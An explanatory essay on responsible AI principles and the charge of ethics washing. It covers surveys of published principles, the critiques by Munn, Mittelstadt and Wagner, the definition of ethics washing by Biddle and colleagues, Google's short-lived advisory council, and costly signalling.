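# Responsible AI as commitment or window-dressing, and what explainability can add

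## What "responsible AI" promises

Responsible AI is the promise to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) that is fair, explainable, safe, private and accountable. Technology companies, governments, professional societies and charities have made that promise, usually as a short list of principles on a website, and some of the larger companies now publish yearly responsible AI reports. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Responsible AI* that AI researchers had still not agreed on what the term covers. They gathered 17,799 research articles on themes such as privacy, fairness and safety, picked out a core of 380 whose authors used the words "responsible AI", and traced the earliest literature to about 2017.

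Responsible AI overlaps with several other labels. "Explainable AI" mostly refers to technical work on making a system's outputs understandable, "trustworthy AI" emphasises security and safeguards, and "AI ethics" covers everything society expects of the technology. Zhang and colleagues distinguish responsible AI as the step from stating principles to practising them. By that definition, an organisation that has only published its principles is not yet practising responsible AI. Critics suspect that many organisations stop there, and call this ethics washing, which means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it.

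### How the principles arose

The wave began in September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. DeepMind's Suleyman described it in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) as a forum for open discussion and for working out best practices. Microsoft wrote its first principles the same year and, by its own account in *Our approach to responsible AI*, developed them into the six published in *The Future Computed* (2018). Google followed with seven principles in June 2018. Only days earlier, it had confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, as CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

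Public bodies were also writing their own lists. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The group called AI trustworthy if it was lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment.

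Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Later reviews were larger, with the Council of Europe (2020) covering 116 documents and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covering 200.

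### The five principles

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half, and companies also repeat those five.

Fairness means that a system should not treat people worse for reasons that ought not to count. Microsoft gave the example of a tool for screening job applicants. If its designers train it on public employment records, it may pick up the pattern that most software developers are male and favour men for developer jobs, even at a company trying to hire more women.

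The second principle is called "transparency", "explainability" or both. The clearest example is an applicant asking a bank why it turned down their loan.

Safety requires that a system work reliably and not injure anyone. Researchers built a system to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It found that patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. The correlation was real, but it arose because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated these patients faster and more thoroughly. Microsoft wrote that if nobody had noticed this, the system might have advised against admitting them.

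Privacy covers the data that goes into a system and what others can get out of it. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient records should have the right to use them, and should make sure that nobody can work out from the model that a particular patient was among them. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary framework many organisations use, lists such inferences among the new risks that AI brings.

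Accountability means a person or organisation answers for what the system does. If a welfare office stops someone's payments because of a faulty score, an official must be able to hear the complaint and restore the money, and must not use the computer's decision as an excuse.

### Nineteen companies, much the same text

In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) looked for companies that develop AI themselves and had publicly committed to principles for it. The search, which was in English and excluded Chinese companies, found 24. Five had committed only by joining the Partnership on AI, and de Laat set out the exact wording of the other 19 companies' principles side by side. The table below shows how closely the companies agree, alongside the earlier survey of guidelines of every kind.

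| Principle | Companies naming it, of 19 (de Laat) | Guidelines naming it, of 84 (Jobin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 19 | 68 |
| Transparency or explainability | 18 | 73 |
| Safety or security | 17 | 60 |
| Privacy | 13 | 47 |
| Accountability or responsibility | 13 | 60 |

Sixteen of the 19 companies named at least four of the five. The lists from a phone maker, a consultancy and a video-game firm were nearly the same.

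Some of that likeness comes from the sorting. De Laat devised the column headings and counted "inclusivity", "no bias" and "equal access" as fairness. Jobin and colleagues grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency. With categories this broad, two organisations can fall under the same heading while promising different things.

The second row shows this best. Of its 18 companies, eight used both "transparency" and "explainability", four used only "transparency" and three only "explainability". Of the other three, Google promised "relevant explanations", Microsoft paired transparency with "intelligibility", and Deutsche Telekom paired it with "no black boxes". De Laat thought that "security" had acquired a fairly definite meaning but that these words had not. Suppose a bank has promised explainable lending and turns someone down. It could describe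 in general how its model arrives at predictions, tell the applicant how much income, debts and payment history each counted in this case, or say that the loan would have gone through with €3,000 less debt. All three fit the promise, but an applicant who wants to reapply next year would much rather have the last.

Guideline writers differed just as much over what an organisation should disclose. Jobin and colleagues found calls to disclose source code, a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it, the name of whoever is responsible, and the amount invested in AI. Among the proposed remedies, audits were suggested mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector. The Council of Europe reviewed a larger set of documents and similarly found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

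De Laat's comparison also describes only the situation in early 2021. By August 2026, Google had reduced *Our AI Principles* to three broad headings, starting with "bold innovation", and the text under them no longer mentioned explanations, transparency or accountability.

### Principle, commitment, standard, law

A principle is a general statement of what AI should be, such as "AI should be fair", that names no particular act. A commitment is a public promise to do or refrain from something, specific enough that outsiders could see it broken. Google's 2018 post includes the principle "Be socially beneficial". It also pledges not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, which is a commitment because a reporter who found Google building such a weapon could show that it had broken the pledge.

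Google said it would design systems that provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". It worded this as a commitment ("we will"), but Google judges what is appropriate and relevant, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Google called its full set of principles "concrete standards", but CBS News reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be held accountable for following them.

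A promise can be called a commitment without being one in this sense. Starting in 2023, the White House collected what it called voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from an item on public reporting, the text gave the public no way to verify what a company had done. The items were also nearly identical for every signatory, so companies that largely do not develop models promised to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

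A standard here means a set of detailed requirements for who has to do what, and at which stage of a project. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard grew out of its principles. As Zhang and colleagues described it, each principle comes with targets, the people to whom they apply, and steps with milestones. If an employee fails to meet such a requirement, a colleague can point to the failure. But Microsoft can also rewrite the standard, and it reported in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it had "re-engineered" it that year.

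A company cannot rewrite the law or control its enforcement. *Recital 171*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, describes a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious consequences for the person. The explanation must be clear and meaningful enough for people to exercise their rights. Unlike the phrase "relevant explanations", the recital specifies who may ask for an explanation, who must provide it and in which cases.

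### Disclosure by an organisation, explanation of a decision

From here on, transparency means what an organisation discloses about a system, such as its data, tests and uses. Explainability means the degree to which people can get understandable and accurate reasons for what a system does. A system can have one without the other. A bank might publish its training data, its error rates and an outside audit, and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her. Another bank might give every applicant a reason but keep its error rates secret.

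Others use these terms more loosely. For Microsoft, transparency means that "AI systems should be understandable", which is closer to explainability. NIST uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats explainability as a means to transparency, and acknowledges that nobody has settled what transparency covers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to the distinction drawn here. In *What goes into an explanation?*, it separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation took proper care in building and running a system, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a particular result in everyday language.

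The distinction between disclosure and explanation matters because they serve different people. Disclosure mostly helps regulators, journalists and researchers who want to judge the system as a whole, while an explanation helps the person affected by a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) traces through the European guidelines how explaining a decision to that person gives them the information they need to contest it.

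The think tank CERRE (2022) cautioned that an explanation is not always a valid justification. For example, a bank may truthfully tell an applicant that it refused her because her postcode lowered her score. The explanation is accurate, but the reason is a bad one and probably gives her grounds for a complaint.

### Scores, text, and why people cannot read the models

Two kinds of system come up throughout the debate. The first scores people. It takes in facts about a loan applicant, a job candidate or a patient and returns a number, which somebody then acts on. The number is a prediction, and staff can misread it. Microsoft gave the example of a model that predicts a 70 percent risk of default. Even if that figure is exactly right, a loan officer who reads it as "bad risk" and refuses everyone with that score will turn away many people who would have repaid, about 30 percent of those refused.

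Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the second kind. They take in text and produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. The same model may draft a letter, write a program or advise on a medical symptom, so there is often no single decision to explain and no fixed list of inputs that could explain it.

Some scoring models are interpretable, meaning that a person can read them directly. A bank's scorecard might add 20 points for a steady job and subtract 15 for a missed payment, and anyone can work out the score by hand. In a neural network, each unit multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple curve and sends the output to the next layer, which repeats the process. Even a small network, with 20 facts about an applicant and two layers of 100 units, has 12,100 weights (2,000 into the first layer, 10,000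 between the layers and 100 to the final score), and large language models have billions. In the small network, no single weight stands for "debt", and the effect of an extra €1,000 of debt on the score depends on everything else about the applicant.

Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. A company could publish every weight and readers might still not understand why the model produces its outputs. Microsoft conceded in 2018 that publishing the algorithms behind AI systems "will rarely provide meaningful transparency". Its suggestions included checking whether a simpler model would do the job. That is sometimes possible, though NIST warns that an organisation may have to give up some accuracy. Otherwise, somebody has to produce the reasons afterwards by a separate method and then show that they match what the model computes. Asking a language model to explain itself does not remove the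 need for this, since its answer is more output from the same weights.

A bank that promises explainable lending but uses a neural network therefore cannot keep that promise just by disclosing its files. One question is whether the promise changes what the bank does. The other is whether a technical measure, such as a method that gives every refused applicant a reason she can check and dispute, can make the bank keep it.

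## The argument that the principles are empty, and the replies

Critics have given four reasons for thinking that published AI principles change nothing or even do harm. Some find the principles too vague to follow. Others point out that AI development lacks institutions to enforce them. Others suspect that companies publish principles to avoid legislation, and a few reject "responsible AI" as a goal. These complaints need different answers. Proof that executives are sincere does not answer the complaint about missing institutions, because a company can believe in its principles and still have nobody to enforce them. Nor does proof of bad motives show that a company broke its principles, since it may behave well for fear of a scandal.

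### Vague, isolated and without penalties

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, made the bluntest case. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI principles are "meaningless", because people attach incompatible meanings to words such as "fairness" and "privacy", and a company can pick whichever meaning suits it.
2. They are "isolated", because the engineers who would have to apply them work in an industry, and come out of degree courses, that largely ignore ethics.
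3. They are "toothless", because nothing happens to a company that disregards them.
4. Therefore the principles do not reduce the harm that AI does.
5. Money and expertise are limited, and whatever goes into principles cannot go into something that works. Therefore the principles are dangerous as well as useless.

Munn illustrates the first premise with a European advisory group that wants AI to be sustainable. Advocates of free trade and deregulation could say that they sustain life on the planet too, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Munn illustrates the third premise with the advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which had no power to veto projects.

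The principle of fairness is loosely worded, but it also has a deeper problem, which is that two reasonable ideas of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank uses a model to label applicants high risk, whom it refuses, or low risk, whom it accepts. One reasonable idea of fairness is that a label should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The model meets this standard for two groups if, in both, 60 percent of the high-risk applicants and 10 percent of the low-risk ones would default. Now suppose that 20 percent of the first group would default overall, and 40 percent of the second. The model must then label 20 of every 100 applicants in the first group high risk, and 60 of every 100 in the second. As a result, the bank refuses 8 of the 80 people in the first group who would have repaid (10 percent), and 24 of the 60 in the second (40 percent). This treats the second group badly by another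 reasonable standard, that reliable borrowers should run the same risk of refusal whatever their group. The bank can even out the two rates only by letting the labels mean different things in the two groups, and the principle that AI should be fair does not settle which standard to choose.

Defenders of guidelines reply that a principle may leave this choice open if a more detailed requirement settles it. A guideline can oblige the bank to pick one measure of fairness, publish it and report the results. An outsider can then check whether the bank did as it said, without anyone having to settle what fairness really is. De Laat argued similarly that the software companies have released for measuring bias gives people something definite to argue about, because it offers a menu of precise measures, though critics complain that such tools reduce ethics to arithmetic. Munn's first premise therefore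 holds for a bare list of values but not for a guideline that forces a choice.

Munn's evidence for the second premise is mixed. It includes a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60 percent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and a review of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professional conduct but not the wider effects of technology on society. Both findings are troubling, but neither shows much about whether an engineer would test a loan model for bias. Interviews at five companies developing AI are more relevant. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. This is a claim about conduct, which more studies of the same kind could confirm or refute.

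Statutes also need someone to enforce them, so the answer to a lack of penalties may be to keep the principles and add enforcement. For many products sold in the EU, for example, the manufacturer itself applies the CE mark to declare that the product meets European safety rules, and the authorities can act against a false declaration.

The step from "useless" to "dangerous" is the weakest. Munn doesn't estimate what organisations spend on principles or what they would otherwise have done with the money. Munn also praises alternatives such as datasheets, which document where a data set came from and what it is fit for, and model cards, which report how well a model performs for different groups of people. De Laat traced datasheets mainly to employees of Microsoft and model cards to employees of Google, and both companies have well-known principles. This counts against the idea that principles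 crowd out such tools, though it does not prove that the principles produced them. Supporting the claim would require evidence that organisations audit their systems less after publishing principles.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reached a more cautious conclusion with a better argument. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which reassures supporters because medicine is the best-studied case of applied ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles guide doctors only because medicine also has four other features. AI development lacks all four, so the resemblance gives no reason to expect the same success.

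Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and the law backs it with fiduciary duties, which require them to put the patient's interests first. A developer who builds a credit model has no equivalent of the patient. The developer's company owes its main duty to its shareholders, and an applicant the model rejects may not be a customer.

Medicine also has a long history of failures that it can learn from. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Mittelstadt found the codes of the two largest computing associations, the IEEE and the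 ACM, short and theoretical by comparison.

The third difference is method. Hospitals use ethics committees, review boards and precedents to turn "respect the patient's autonomy" into a rule about consent. In AI, somebody has to make a new choice at each step from principle to technical requirement, and people who agree on the principle may still disagree on the choice. Everyone at the bank may agree that lending should be fair but be evenly split over which of the two measures of fairness to use.

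Finally, doctors are accountable for their work. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and a patient can sue for malpractice. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can still write software.

Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of whether professional codes affect behaviour. The mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical conduct, but codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This is probably the most useful evidence in this dispute, though it covers codes in many occupations, not AI principles in particular. It counts against any company that offers its published principles as proof of good behaviour. It also counts against Munn's claim that such principles are useless, because codes did affect conduct when organisations enforced them.

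Mittelstadt argues that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, and proposes adding independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police, and more attention to business models than to the morals of individual engineers. Comparing organisations that enforce their principles with those that only publish them could provide evidence of whether such measures work.

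One reply is that a young field naturally lacks institutions, and that vague principles are the normal first step towards them. People agree on generalities, standards bodies work out the details, and legislators make some of the results binding. The EU's experience partly supports this. The European expert group had to write ethics guidelines first and recommendations for regulation second, and the EU has since passed the AI Act. Mittelstadt's point about accountability is therefore weaker than it was in 2019 for the systems the act covers.

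In American medicine, however, the scandal and the statute came before the principles. The National Research Act set up the commission that wrote the Belmont principles. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) retells an account of the commission's discussions by Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, two philosophers who worked on it. The members came from very different backgrounds, yet they could usually agree on what to do about a specific issue. They began to disagree when they turned to moral theory. Starting from general principles is therefore one approach among several, and nothing guarantees that an organisation that starts there will go further. The defence also weakens with time. It was fair for a list published in 2018, but it is a poor excuse for a company that in 2026 has the same list and has done nothing to put it into practice.

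### Ethics as a way to hold off the law

The argument from strategy concerns motives. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics the new "industry self-regulation", and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge a year later. Put together, their reasoning is this:

1. A law binds a company, whereas its own ethics code does not.
2. While companies and governments discuss ethics, legislation looks less urgent.
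3. Companies gain from the delay, because they can leave their business models as they are.
4. Therefore companies promote ethics in order to delay or prevent regulation.

The last line does not follow from the one before it. People benefit from many things they did not plan, so a benefit from delay is only a reason for suspicion. The weaker conclusion, that talk of ethics delays regulation whatever anyone intended, is easier to test.

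Wagner's first example was a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government because the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis. The second was the European Commission's plan to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission would not simply enforce these rights. Rewritten as ethical guidance, they become "potential fundamental rights" that a citizen cannot go to court over. Wagner did not want to abandon ethics, and proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law.

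Metzinger had better access, since he sat on the expert group that wrote the European guidelines. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quoted and endorsed his charge that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pressed the group to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final version. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and another three from lobbying associations,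 while only four were experts in ethics.

This is good evidence about conduct, and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, gave a similar account of the pressure from industry. These accounts are weaker evidence that companies wanted the guidelines in order to stop a law. Industry was also not behind every deletion. A section on long-term risks disappeared after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that it would not finish the ethics guidelines on time. The delay was temporary, though, and the AI Act later banned social scoring, which had been on Metzinger's list.

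De Laat found that about 10 of the 24 committed companies had publicly supported government regulation by early 2021, which counts against the argument from strategy. The regulation they supported varied a good deal. The table gives the main positions and, for contrast, includes SAP, which opposed new legislation.

| Company | Position on government regulation (de Laat) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Rules for facial recognition software |
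| Google | Rules for uses such as self-driving cars and drones, in proportion to the risk; a moratorium on facial recognition |
| Microsoft | New laws for specific matters such as privacy and facial recognition |
| IBM | "Precision regulation" of specific uses, in proportion to the risk |
| Intel | Privacy rules |
| Facebook | Privacy rules like the EU's; rules on harmful online content |
| Telefónica | Rules that apply after the event and not in advance; regulatory sandboxes |
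| McKinsey | Sandboxes; companies to take part in regulating AI in cars, health care and education |
| Tieto | Rules for concrete uses that do not hinder innovation; sandboxes; people to opt out of data use, not opt in |
| SAP | No need for new legislation on AI |

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Most of these companies wanted rules for particular uses, and five singled out facial recognition or other biometric identification. Few wanted anything that would restrict AI in general. Tieto's preference for opting out would leave a company free to use personal data until somebody objected. So the companies asked for regulation, but mostly for a narrow and flexible kind. This refutes the claim that all of them opposed any law, but they may still have hoped to shape the law. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether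 they did, because the EU itself chose to put its heaviest duties on high-risk uses.

De Laat thought that the companies' ethical initiatives had not delayed regulation. Companies began publishing principles in large numbers in early 2018, and from the middle of that year Microsoft, IBM and Google were publicly offering to cooperate with regulators. But these offers don't settle whether regulation was delayed, because nobody knows how soon Europe would have legislated if there had been no guidelines to write first. De Laat also conceded that some companies may at first have hoped for weaker or later regulation, and found one, SAP, that came close to admitting it by recommending a global code of conduct as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". That recommendation is better evidence of intention than any inference from who benefits.

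Van Maanen objected that de Laat relied on what companies had published about themselves. This is a serious limitation, since a company risks little by supporting regulation on its website when no bill is under debate. Lobbying records and internal documents would be stronger evidence. For example, one could compare what a company published with what it told legislators about a particular clause.

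In August 2026, *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, made an extreme version of the argument from intentions. It said that believing technology capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics is naive, and that companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, much as others had hired bioethicists before. If the profit motive alone proves bad faith, the charge can't be tested, because no conduct could count in a company's favour. But the post also claimed that these companies refuse any change that would slow development or hurt profits. One well-documented case of a company delaying or dropping a lucrative product on its ethicists' advice would be a counterexample.

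### Rejecting "responsible use"

Some critics think that adjectives like "trustworthy" shouldn't be applied to AI. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. An untrustworthy company with reliable AI will do its harm more efficiently. He nevertheless considered the European guidelines the best in the world. His warning about wording is sound, but a careful writer can meet it by promising that the bank, not its model, will act responsibly.

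*Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026), makes an argument that rewording the principles cannot answer. It is directed at people who admit that AI does harm but want to keep room for using it well. Bender and Muldowney argue that the harms lie in the systems at large, in the companies behind them and in governments increasingly in thrall to those companies, and that careful use by an individual leaves all of this in place. On their account, anyone who defends responsible use also ends up defending the companies, and they conclude that the middle ground is "untenable".

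The six problems of the title are habits that Bender and Muldowney have noticed in people who defend that position. These people take criticism of a tool as an attack on its users, or treat doubts about it as indifference to the needs it might meet. They accuse critics who eat meat or fly of hypocrisy, and they complain about tone. They credit "AI" with scientific results from fields they do not know, and they say that the tools are dangerous for others but safe in their own careful hands. Most of these habits have no bearing on whether the people defending the position are right. But Bender and Muldowney raise a real difficulty about the last one when they ask how users who say that they check every output and are not losing their skills could know that this is true. Researchers could test such claims by measuring these users' errors and skills over time.

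Their advice leaves more room for responsible use than their conclusion suggests. They want people to judge each technology separately instead of talking about "AI" as one thing. Optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into machine-readable text, is useful to researchers and journalists, who can use it without defending chatbots. They suggest that journalists ask what a tool can do that older methods cannot, what evidence there is that it works as advertised, and whether the result outweighs the ethical problems. A conscientious defender of responsible use would ask much the same questions. Evidence alone will not settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether using a company's product makes a person complicit in what the company does.

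Five months earlier, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt had criticised the habit of putting all the blame on the technology. He coined "us-washing" for criticism of AI that flatters the critics. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its own faults onto an animal and feels clean afterwards. His example is a notice he once saw taped to a till at a railway station: "smile when you give change". A society that orders its cashiers to smile, he argues, should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that commiserate on command. He also holds consumers partly responsible, since they wanted such things before chatbots existed.

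Harcourt's argument bears on Bender and Muldowney's insistence that the problem is not the personal ethics of the user, though he was not writing about them. If millions of people want a machine that flatters them, the company that supplies it is only part of the explanation. Still, shared responsibility need not be equal. An applicant whom a bank refuses did not choose the bank's model and could not have inspected it, so it would be odd to hold her partly responsible for its faults.

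### Whether to keep ethics at all

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) argued that critics who respond to companies' misuse of ethics by giving up on it, and relying on law or political pressure instead, repeat the companies' mistake. Companies reduce ethics to a tool when they treat it as a matter of boards and codes, and critics do the same when they dismiss it because the boards and codes do not work. Bietti found three misunderstandings behind such dismissals: that moral philosophy is just a public relations façade, that it competes with political organising, and that it is an ivory-tower pursuit with no practical use. Bietti saw moral philosophy as a way of inquiring that people need in order to compare policies, including regulation. For example, someone who wants a law on fair lending still has to decide which kind of fairness it should require.

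The University of Bayreuth's *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026), which presents a paper by Astrid Schomäcker and colleagues, makes the distinction more precise. AI ethics can aim to produce, communicate or apply knowledge, and people pursue it in research, education, system-building and governance. Guidelines are only one instrument, so evidence that they have little influence on developers does not show whether teaching or research is useful.

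This defence succeeds, but it does little for companies. Bietti defends moral philosophy, and a bank that publishes five principles is not doing moral philosophy. Van Maanen accepts that abusing ethics is different from practising it, but asks why ethics has been so easy to abuse. He answers that academics, too, have treated ethics as the writing of lists. General principles are detached from particular cases, so a company can adopt them without changing anything. He would begin with questions about a concrete practice, adapted from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss: who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the arrangement seem legitimate? He adds a fourth question, about whom to involve in asking these. He would call the activity politics, partly because he thinks a public relations department would find that label harder to use.

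Applied to the bank, these questions raise matters that a list of principles leaves out, such as who profits when the model refuses a reliable borrower and whether anyone consulted the people it scores. But judging case by case has its own weakness, which van Maanen illustrates with the Catholic casuists. For centuries they settled moral questions by comparing cases, until Blaise Pascal accused them of drifting further from their beliefs with each new case. A bank that decided every case on its merits could drift in the same way, and a refused applicant would have no fixed wording to hold it to.

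## How to tell a commitment from a display

Fixed wording helps a refused applicant only if somebody can find out whether the bank keeps to it. An outsider who wants to accuse the bank of ethics washing therefore needs a definition based on what outsiders can see. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) reviewed 15 publications that define the term and found that they commonly describe an organisation that signals it cares about ethics but whose intentions or behaviour fall short of that signal. Their own definition uses only behaviour, so an organisation is ethics washing if its acts are not "sufficiently aligned" with its signal.

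The reason for defining ethics washing by conduct rather than intent is practical. Nobody outside a bank can observe what its directors intend, but anyone who collects its refusal letters can see whether they contain reasons. The definition therefore avoids the dispute over whether companies published principles to delay legislation. Some of its results may seem odd. A bank that explains its refusals only because its lawyers fear a scandal is not ethics washing, while a bank whose chief executive sincerely believes in explanation is ethics washing if its letters explain nothing. The chief executive's sincerity leaves the applicant no better informed.

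The definition does not settle how large a mismatch has to be to count as ethics washing. A bank that promises reasons to everyone and sends them to 97 percent may be ethics washing, or it may have lost a few letters. Biddle and colleagues suggest weighing the size of the gap against the harm it can do, so that overstating the safety tests of a system that can get people wrongly arrested is worse than an ordinary exaggeration, but they set no threshold. The definition also leaves out motives, which matter for predicting what a company will do, since one that behaves well out of fear may stop when nobody is watching.

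The definition also compares a company's conduct only with its own signal, so a company that is not ethics washing may still behave badly. A lender that treats applicants terribly but never mentions ethics is not ethics washing, and a company can protect itself from the charge by promising less, as Google did when it cut its principles to three broad headings.

### Whether an ethics office has power

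Many companies signal their commitment by setting up an ethics office, a unit that is supposed to keep the work of other units in line with ethical values. Biddle and colleagues call such an office symbolic if it advertises this role without performing it. To tell the difference, they borrow a theory from 1971 about why some departments of an organisation have power, meaning that they can get others to do what they otherwise would not. A unit has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

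- It copes with uncertainty for the organisation. A bank cannot be sure how a new credit model will affect customers or how regulators will react, and the lending division acts on the office's judgement.
- It is hard to replace. Its members know enough about both ethics and AI to spot a problem and can work with engineers, and the bank could not easily find such people elsewhere.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of other units, and the bank's main business would quickly suffer if the office stopped working.

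An office rarely gets this kind of power from goodwill alone. Biddle and colleagues think it could come from customers, the law, or people the organisation cannot do without, such as big investors and scarce engineers. They admit that all of these sources are hard to sustain in a for-profit company.

The condition of centrality is flawed because an office that holds back bad products slows the business down, so closing it might well speed things up. Several companies closed their ethics offices without apparent disruption, which Biddle and colleagues count as evidence against those offices. But a bank that closed its fraud department would also look fine for a few months. The condition works best where closing the office would disrupt the business for another reason, such as a law that requires the office's signature before a launch.

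Their practical questions are more useful. Do projects need the office's approval? Can it refuse, and has it ever done so? Do other units follow its requirements? If an investigator finds even one credit model that engineers changed after the office sent it back, that shows the office has used its power.

Even a powerful office can be part of ethics washing. It might have a real veto but only enough staff to review five of the bank's 80 models. It might waive reviews whenever a deadline is close. Or managers might co-opt it, so that it takes great care over consent forms while helping to hide misconduct.

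### Google's nine-day council

Biddle and colleagues use Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as their example. Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a philosopher, an economist who studied privacy and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. The members were unpaid, and Google's developers could ignore their advice.

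One member of the council, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on the environment, LGBTQ people and immigrants. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it.

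Google's council fails all three conditions. It could discuss the uncertainties of facial recognition, but no launch had to wait for its opinion. Google did not find it hard to replace, since Walker wrote in the note that ended the council that the company would "find different ways of getting outside opinions". And eight outsiders who meet every few months are not central to a company's work. This is a judgment of the council's design and not a criticism of its members, as the council had no time to show what it could do.

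Google's employees had more power than its ethics council. Google blamed "the current environment" for closing the council, but *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported the closure as a response to the protests. If Piper was right, people Google needed changed its plans in little more than a week, which fits Biddle and colleagues' account of where power comes from.

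Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Piper's ideas for a better board. The board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and Google would have to announce whether it had followed them, and why. Google could still reject the advice, but each rejection would embarrass it somewhat.

### Why a promise has to cost something

Employers cannot directly see how able a job applicant is. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that they can infer it from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, provided that degrees are harder for less able people to get. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies this idea to companies' environmental claims. Refitting a factory is a costly signal, but publishing a net-zero pledge costs clean and dirty companies alike next to nothing, so a pledge does not distinguish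 between them.

Let *b* be the benefit of making a pledge, *s* its cost to a sincere firm and *i* its cost to an insincere one. The pledge distinguishes sincere firms from insincere ones only if *s* < *b* < *i*.

Suppose 100 firms are considering a pledge of explainable AI, and 50 of them are sincere. Signing brings in business worth 10 and costs 1. Every firm would gain 9, so all 100 sign, and a customer who picks a signatory still has a 50% chance of getting a sincere firm. Now suppose the pledge comes with checks that raise the cost to 6 for sincere firms and 15 for insincere ones. A sincere firm would still gain 4, but an insincere one would lose 5, so only the sincere firms sign.

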